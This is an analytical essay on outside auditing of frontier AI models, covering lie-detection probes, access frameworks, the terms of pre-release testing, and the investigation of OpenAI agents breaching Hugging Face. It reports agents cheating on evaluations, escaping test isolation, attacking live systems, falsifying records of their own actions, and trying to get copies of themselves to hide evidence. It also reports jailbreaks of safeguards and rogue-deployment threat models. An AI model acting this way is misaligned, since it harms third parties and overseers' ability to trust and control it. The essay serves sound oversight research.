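For the third task, the researchers used four open language models, ranging from a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters to a Qwen model with 72 billion. They took conversations from an existing collection in which the model had hidden instructions to either answer honestly or deceive, and users asked it whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model gave a wrong answer when instructed to deceive but could otherwise answer correctly. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions.

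On average, a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. A probe with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, so 30 times as much data didn't quite make up for the missing layer. With both 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score was 0.98.

The averages hide large differences between models. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model when it used only the text of the replies. Mistral's was also the only model for which more data could replace access to the hidden layers. A regulator that based an access requirement on Gemma might therefore set it too low for Mistral's model, and an auditor wouldn't know this before testing both models.

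The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, the average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind, where a model under pressure changed its normal answer, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, which is about chance. More data often made the results slightly worse, and for some kinds of lies so did more access. The probes may have learned to recognise a model that is following an order to lie, which would not help much in detecting a model that lies for some other reason.

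An auditor of a frontier model would mostly worry about deception that nobody had asked for or labelled. The experiment gives little reason to think that access to the model's internals would be enough to detect such deception with today's methods.

### How far the results reach

Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can be "fungible", meaning that an auditor can exchange one for another. This applies less generally than the abstract suggests. Auditors need little access to find fairness gaps. No number of queries in the experiment could replace access for detecting manipulated answers, and more data usually could not replace it for detecting lies. The results are therefore compatible with Charnock and colleagues' view that some kinds of access have no substitute. They also show that demanding the deepest possible access in every audit would be excessive.

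The study's simulated audits are in some ways easier than real ones. To estimate fairness gaps, the researchers first trained the probe on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they had already measured. No real auditor has a thousand similar models with known gaps. The contour plots also show the best of 64 runs for each combination, chosen by their scores on the final test. This inflates the results in the same way that private testing inflated vendors' scores on Arena.

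In other ways the simulation may understate what auditors can do. A better-designed probe might get more from the same resources, so Goyal and colleagues treat their scores as a minimum. The probe also received a fixed set of queries, whereas a human auditor can follow up a suspicious answer with a more specific question.

The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs and three hidden layers, and learned from invented data. The language models were much closer to commercial products, but the researchers tested them on only one task. The study also didn't vary access to weights, training data, documents or logs, although the researchers suggest that others could extend the method to some of these. In the auditing game, the training data may have mattered most.

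### How to widen access safely

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that something might leak. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to break this worry down into specific risks. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, including people from frontier developers. Google, which controls outsiders' access to its own models, supported the project.

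Their "access–risk matrix" sets six kinds of access, from simple queries to model internals, training data and the computers that run the model, against seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassed safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues give the risks indicative severity ratings, propose safeguards, and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for each one.

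The matrix could help outsiders tell a real security concern from an excuse, because a developer using it would have to say which risk it feared and why the usual safeguard wasn't enough. But the matrix came out of workshop discussions, and its risks and ratings are not exhaustive. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of a May meeting, also reports that the field still has no shared working definition of access, risk or appropriate safeguards.

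The simplest safeguard is a secure room at the developer's premises, where auditors can examine the model on the developer's machines. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit sites. They also argue that auditors may leak less than employees do, because developers regularly try to hire each other's researchers. But a room requires money and staff time, and it lets the developer easily see what the auditor is looking for.

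With a staged interface, the model stays on the developer's servers, and the auditor sends an analysis to run there and receives the results. In one version, the auditor writes and corrects the test using a mock model and mock data, then submits it to run on the real ones. The lie-detection results suggest that such an interface could be useful even if it exposed little of the model. For three of the four models, the developer could have shared just the last hidden layer and given the auditor nearly all the benefit of full access, at least for the kind of lie the probe was trained on.

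The difficulty is deciding which results are safe to send back. Casper and colleagues think sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be harmless, but that some combinations of weights and activations could let an auditor reconstruct the model. Even word probabilities can reveal details of its size and design. Casper and colleagues suggest having someone rule on disputed requests. This seems essential, because otherwise the developer could reject any test it disliked by claiming the results would leak information about the model.

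Secure enclaves are sealed areas of computer hardware that can run a program while keeping its contents hidden, even from the machine's owner. They could protect both sides, because the auditor would never see the weights and the developer would never see the test questions, so it couldn't train a model on them. If Epoch AI had owned the FrontierMath problems, an enclave would have removed much of the worry about OpenAI's access to the solutions. CHAI's heart failure partnership also aimed to protect both sides, with hospital data in place of test questions. According to Charnock and colleagues, such tools still need to handle large computations more efficiently, and enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time.

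A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer would first publish a digital fingerprint of its model, which matches no other model and reveals nothing about the weights. It could then attach a proof to each answer, showing that the fingerprinted model produced that answer from the auditor's query. In principle, this would expose every swapped answer in Goyal and colleagues' second task without giving the auditor access to any hidden layers. Large models are again a problem because the proofs require a lot of extra computation.

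A more fundamental objection is that the claims a developer can prove may not be the ones that matter. Proofs work for exact statements about a calculation, such as "this model got this score on this test". They can settle some disputes, including whether a vendor tested the model it sells, but they can't show that the test was a good one. For example, a cryptographic proof could have certified the 0.87 that Epic's first sepsis model scored at Michigan when late predictions counted, without leaving hospitals any better informed.

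Nobody can currently prove a claim like "This model will not help anyone build a weapon" this way, because it isn't a statement about one calculation. Someone also has to choose which claims to prove, and if the vendor chooses, the result may still be selective disclosure. Auditors therefore still need room to explore. In the auditing game, they couldn't have asked for a proof that the model lacked that particular objective, because they didn't yet know what it was.

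## Pre-release tests of frontier models

Developers let a small group of outsiders test their models before release, often with more access than customers get. METR, a non-profit, measures how much work a model can do without human help. Apollo Research tests for deception, SecureBio for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the security company Irregular for hacking skills. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test for several of these dangers. This testing depends on developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

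### METR's test of GPT-5, step by step

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 is unusually well documented. OpenAI gave METR the first checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in development, on July 10 and released GPT-5 on August 7. OpenAI requires its outside testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

Testers worked through an API, the kind of connection that customers' software uses, so the model never left OpenAI's servers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that surveyed developers' safety practices in 2025, reports that OpenAI let outside testers use the model with its normal filters, with the filters switched off, or in a "helpful-only" version that had no training to refuse harmful requests. Testers need the normal filters to check the safeguards, but they need them off to measure what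 the model can do, because a refusal would hide the ability. OpenAI also offered, where technically feasible, not to store testers' queries.

METR could also read GPT-5's reasoning, the text the model writes for itself before it answers. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI system searched this text and detected many cases of cheating, but that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, though such a checklist is useful only if the developer answers honestly.

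METR sent OpenAI its preliminary results on August 1, six days before the release. OpenAI then reviewed METR's report before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed some of the omitted material in a forum comment: details of the checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on the preliminary results. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

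The last step is the system card, in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI lets testers fact-check its summary of their findings, but it has the final say on what the card contains, according to the Future of Life Institute. METR also published its own report on GPT-5, so readers could compare it with the system card.

### What testers sign

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with testers. Testers may use their results in non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval to publish. Confidential information includes the tester's own work, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract. In one excerpt, the confidentiality obligation ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results.

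Under the same contract excerpt, testers can publish results from a publicly released version without OpenAI's permission, but not results from an unreleased one. Outside testers often work on early checkpoints, which may differ from the finished product. OpenAI could therefore keep a finding about an early checkpoint confidential even after the model goes on sale. A tester can repeat the work on the released model and publish the results, but too late to affect the release.

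Other developers' terms vary, as the Future of Life Institute found in late 2025, partly from the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer | Longest continuous access before release | Publication by testers | Testers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not given | After company review and possible redaction | Yes |
| OpenAI | Two to three weeks | Pre-release findings need approval; tests of the released model do not | Yes |
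| Google DeepMind | Three to five weeks | Not given; Google's staff reviewed the findings and wrote the reports | No |
| xAI | More than five weeks | After company review and possible redaction | No |
| Z.ai | Not given | Free after release | Yes, a Chinese government institute |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Google and xAI claimed the longest testing windows but did not name their testers, so outsiders cannot ask the testers to confirm those claims.

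### How long testers get

The blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, has the fullest public list of testing windows, with quotations from system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models on the list, did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. Other sources support some of the figures. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 confirms that the UK institute had three working days, and OpenAI's survey answer is consistent with the three weeks listed for GPT-5.

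| Model | Date | Tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks (METR) or 15 days (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute and Apollo | Less than a week |
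| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of attacks on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Not stated in METR's report |

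(The two figures for o3 may well agree, since three working weeks contain 15 working days.)

Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The comparisons in the table are mixed and cover only a few models each, so they neither confirm nor refute this. METR's windows at OpenAI grew from about a week to three weeks in 2025, then fell to two. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models dropped from eight days to three working days between two releases. Testers in the table usually had less than 20 working days, the period considered appropriate for most tests under a European code of practice.

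The missing entries in the blogger's list are a bigger problem than the short ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes cyber tests by Irregular, CAISI and the UK institute and a deception test by Apollo, but gives no dates. The list ends with that model, although outside testing has continued. Anthropic says the UK institute tested Claude Opus 5 on simulated computer networks, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

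Dye's problem also arises when a tester is absent, because outsiders cannot tell why. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no model evaluations between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic released several models in between, including Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Perhaps nobody invited METR, or it was busy with other work, of which it had plenty. Outsiders would see the same gap if a report had been blocked.

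The documented testing periods overstate how much testing was possible. Researchers told Axios that they often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. Computing power also limits the results. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills, it allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt on its simulated networks. According to OpenAI's system card, the model's performance was still improving at that limit. The institute's scores are therefore better read as a minimum for what a well-funded attacker could get from the model.

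### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often said that it was probably being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, so the results were weak evidence of how it would behave with them. Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments that would take a long time to develop, and decided to give no formal assessment. Anthropic published a statement, co-written by Apollo, that the testing was not evidence for or against the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its makers intend).

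Apollo's refusal was sensible, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it. A less careful tester could have truthfully reported that it found no serious problems, and many readers would have taken that as approval. But Anthropic released the model ten days after Apollo received the second checkpoint, without waiting for the extra experiments.

In its three working days, the UK institute found no case in which Opus 4.6 sabotaged AI safety research. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the two previous models. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for its predecessors. So, at least in the institute's scenarios, it was better at recognising tests but mentioned them less often. The institute warned that this complicated its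 findings, and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

More time would have helped Apollo, but it wouldn't have solved the underlying problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the settings in which a model was tested.

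### GPT-5.6 Sol: deep access and company approval

OpenAI gave METR generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol for METR's June 2026 report, but kept tight control over publication. It supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It also provided the model's raw reasoning, written answers to a questionnaire about risk, and accounts of misbehaviour inside the company.

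METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. The attempt failed because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result then depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

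| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and that its software and research abilities were not far beyond those of existing models. Because the outside test had not produced a reliable estimate, METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores supplied by the developer, OpenAI.

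OpenAI also told METR about some worrying behaviour by the model, including attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found this partly reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught these fairly obvious cases, it would probably catch more dangerous ones too. But METR added that it might worry more about a future model that showed less misbehaviour, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR argued that a pre-release test can't distinguish a well-behaved model from a secretive one, because this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

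OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text on the evaluation. According to METR, the two sides informally understood that this review would check for confidential information and not interfere with conclusions about risk. METR also said it made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR still called the arrangement "an excellent step forward" and defended a developer's right to protect its trade secrets.

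METR's account of the review is credible, but this was not a very hard test of the informal understanding, because the conclusion suited OpenAI. A better test came in February 2026, when Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic gave METR non-public material to review the argument, and METR (2026) judged publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR released both the original review and an updated version, with an appendix explaining the differences. So testers with privileged access can publish criticism, at least when a developer allows it.

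System cards contain unflattering results too. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes Apollo's finding that the model lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. Publishing such results is better than selective disclosure, but readers still can't know what a developer has left out.

### Four developers open their internal models

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined companies instead of a single model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information such as how their staff used the models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without anyone's knowledge or permission.

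METR asked what the agents could do, whether they would try, and whether safeguards would stop them. To judge ability, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. To judge whether agents would try, it studied incidents described in public documents or reported privately by companies, as well as cheating in its own tests. It examined safeguards partly by asking the companies about their monitoring and partly by testing how misleading a model's written reasoning could be.

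METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a priority. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme action to gain long-term power, but it expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

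METR calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. It makes the claim in a document for its donors, but the access does seem to have been unprecedented. The approach also suits the problem better than a test just before release. As Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out, a model can do harm inside the company long before the public gets it, and much of the risk depends on the company's controls. For GPT-5, outside testers finished only after OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely. (Apollo wants to place its own evaluators inside developers, so it has an interest in this argument.)

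The publication terms were better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote a private report for each company and a single public report. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. A company therefore could not stop METR from reaching an unwelcome conclusion, though it could withhold the evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader.

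In a later report, from November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had seen internal data and interviewed staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a post by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. He also said that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder for others to check.

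### Rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. A rival has the staff, computers and expertise for a serious test, and little reason to overlook flaws. But it isn't a third party, because it gains if customers lose confidence in the other company. When the testing is mutual, each company also has a reason to be gentle, since the other can retaliate.

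Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models. It found some "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially a willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but less good at resisting jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests of scheming, they did especially well on some and especially badly on others.

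These findings do not look like an attack on a competitor, and Anthropic's praise for o3 and o4-mini is more credible because it came from a rival. But the exchange covered models that were already on sale, so it could not have affected their release. By the time the companies published the results in August, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Opus 4.1.

### The developers' side

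Developers have a reasonable case for keeping some control. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by arguing that an explanation of what was speeding up its research would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. The argument is hard to dismiss, but nobody can assess it without reading the redacted passages.

Some tests are also impractical for outsiders. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous it could become if someone retrained it for harm. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment and expertise to test this. OpenAI therefore ran the experiments itself and spent several weeks showing outsiders its methods and results. It changed some of its methods on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. The reviewers could judge how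 well the experiments were designed without running them.

Outside testing can cause harm, as it did when Anthropic's models broke into three companies from a contractor's misconfigured test setup. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had temporarily halted outside cyber tests. The pause was sensible because each outside organisation that runs a capable hacking model is another place where the barriers around the model can fail.

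In-house tests can go wrong in the same way, as when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during safety testing, so the contractor's mistake is a weak argument for keeping tests in-house. In both cases, isolating the test systems better would have helped more than having fewer testers. While outside tests are paused, the developer is also the only judge of its models' hacking skills, so it should resume them once it has fixed the isolation.

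### Voluntary government tests

Government institutes don't depend on developers for money or business, so they should be in a stronger position than a non-profit or a contractor. Some may also have expertise that private testers lack. But the British and American institutes have tested models by agreement with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US institute in August 2024, and that November the two institutes published their first joint evaluation, which covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

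The US institute then authorised a company, Scale AI, to test models on its behalf so that smaller developers could take part. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, developers could choose whether to share their results with government institutes. They could therefore disclose results selectively.

The testing of GPT-5.5 shows how little power a government tester has over a release. OpenAI gave both institutes a version close to the final model and another that refused fewer hacking requests. In the UK institute's tests, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours. The institute also tested the safeguards meant to keep such abilities from criminals. After six hours of work, its experts had a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber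 request OpenAI had given them.

OpenAI changed the safeguards several times in response, but the version it sent to the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without that check. It said the final configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified. This is useful evidence, but it does not show that the safeguards would block a new attack, and the UK institute had earlier needed only six hours to find one.

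Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards were good enough, though it accepts that they may have been. OpenAI disclosed the failed check in its system card, which a less open company might not have done. Delaying the release until the institute could repeat the test would have answered the question, but nobody had the power to require a delay.

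The Trump administration has since drawn up a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, but told a handful of technology companies at a private meeting that it would not publish the framework. Semafor reports that people in the industry worry that companies outside the meeting may not volunteer for a review they know little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons.

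The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them. That reason doesn't apply to the basic rules, such as how long a review lasts, who sees the results and what happens if a model does badly. Without knowing those rules, a customer who hears that a model has been through a government review can't tell what the government examined or whether the model passed.

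## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

After an AI system does damage, outsiders need to know whether the developer's account is true, but the developer usually holds most of the evidence.

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to break into software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the AI agents taking the test from one another and the internet, but many of them found a way to communicate. Between July 11 and 13, hundreds of them took part in an attack that broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models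 had carried it out.

Hugging Face could check part of OpenAI's account itself. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Those records showed what the intruder did on Hugging Face's systems, but not why it did so or what else the agents had been doing at OpenAI. That evidence was in OpenAI's transcripts, which contain each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote before acting.

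### Six days and seven questions

OpenAI let three outsiders read the transcripts: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which they published on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

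The outside investigators agreed with OpenAI in advance on seven questions, which covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in went, how well OpenAI had investigated it, and whether the planned fixes would be enough.

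It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern. METR had just published its view of what such an investigation should cover, which included both topics. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, which left out the message boards its agents had been using in training since May and an attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

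The outside researchers could not query the main model involved, an unreleased research model, so they could not test whether different instructions would have stopped it. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to the model. The outside researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request data, but they could question staff and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

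### How the evidence grew

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On August 3, the researchers asked for broader data but said they would go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

The researchers then checked how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They took random messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the author of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the agents' activity.

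For the third visit, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. This time it found them with a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a probable author. They concluded that they now had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

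The larger set of transcripts changed the findings. The researchers learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. They would have missed this if they had stopped after two days, as planned, even if OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts in good faith.

### AI agents as readers

Three people could not have read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. Many had several million tokens, and even at one million each, reading them would take one person about 30 years of full-time work. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

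The AI readers made several mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label. The first AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

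Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, though they didn't notice it doing so. They checked samples by hand, but the AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, so the researchers often had to trust it.

This matters most for claims that something did not happen. If an AI reader reports that an agent falsified a record, a person can look at the record, but confirming that agents hardly ever tried to deceive people would require searching everything again. The first scan for deception had missed the falsified records.

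### What OpenAI removed and what the authors changed

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. The authors' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published report, so the authors paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how the main model was trained and used. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

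OpenAI also commented on the drafts, in four rounds between August 2 and August 24. In response, the authors corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They made these edits themselves and stand by their substantive claims. But they say in a footnote that METR's work relies on good relationships with developers, and that they knew their conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that these considerations affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction.

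This is unusually frank, and it makes their assurance about the conclusions more believable. It also means readers should not infer much from the report's mild tone. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report earlier in the year, it published both the original and revised reviews. Doing the same here would have been a good solution.

### The two accounts compared

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Agents whose tasks were impossible to solve through the specified flaw looked for ways to cheat and found messages from others doing the same. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but carried on. Three to six considered alerting a human, but none did.

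OpenAI's technical report agrees with much of this, but the two accounts differ on some important points.

| | Outside investigators | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the attack | About 95% of agents ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly the research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Impossible tasks | Contributed; ExploitGym's makers estimate 30–40% of tasks | Contributed; no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) |
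| Purpose of the attack | Mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked | To find solutions to the tasks |
| Falsified records | At least 96 transcripts | Attempts, but none that affected the logs its graders or monitors see |
| Attempts to deceive people | Rare and weak signs | Little evidence |
| Missed warnings | Outside the agreed scope | Several, from May onwards |
| Whether current monitoring would have caught it | Outside the agreed scope | Yes, more than a day before the break-in |

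(If both figures for impossible tasks are right, models must have solved some tasks by a route the test's makers did not intend.)

The disagreement about the purpose of the attack matters. In July, Fortune (2026) also reported that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. A developer can deal with that by keeping the answers out of reach. Agents that study a scorer to fool it are a more serious problem, because they could undermine any test the developer runs, including its safety tests.

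The investigators' explanation seems more likely. Many of the agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they had no solution to steal. They had worked out how to generate the codes that counted as proof of success, but they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject codes obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have just submitted the codes. Still, most of the evidence about motives came through the AI readers, and some agents may well have been looking for answers too.

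The two accounts of the falsified records are hard to reconcile. The investigators say that agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, mostly in small and obvious tests of the method. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. OpenAI may have meant different logs. It had seen several drafts of the investigators' report, but they did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not ask about the discrepancy.

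OpenAI's report is more damaging about the company's conduct than the outside report is. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using an internal server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5 OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the server. It replaced the server and resumed cyber tests on July 7, the day before the agents got back onto the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these failures. The outside investigators could say little about the failures because they saw only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the server.

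OpenAI also admits that cheating increased during the training runs behind the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded it. No outsider has checked whether this account is complete, or whether OpenAI's new monitoring would have alerted its security team in time, as the company claims. Even a timely alert might not have stopped the attack, because staff received an alert on June 27 and let the test continue.

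OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. But its report lists CrowdStrike among the experts retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers, which leaves CrowdStrike's independence in doubt.

### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). Goyal and colleagues, citing the local news site Mission Local, say the Hugging Face incident did not trigger this duty. The law covers four kinds of incident, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and three of them clearly do not fit this one.

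| Reportable incident | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | No |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised | No, because the harm was too small |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No, because there was no known death or injury |
| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | Arguably |

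Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk can involve a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which fairly describes what happened. But *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the risk must also threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The article also notes that amendments to the bill added the condition about death or injury. Without it, the agents' escape from OpenAI's control would probably have been reportable.

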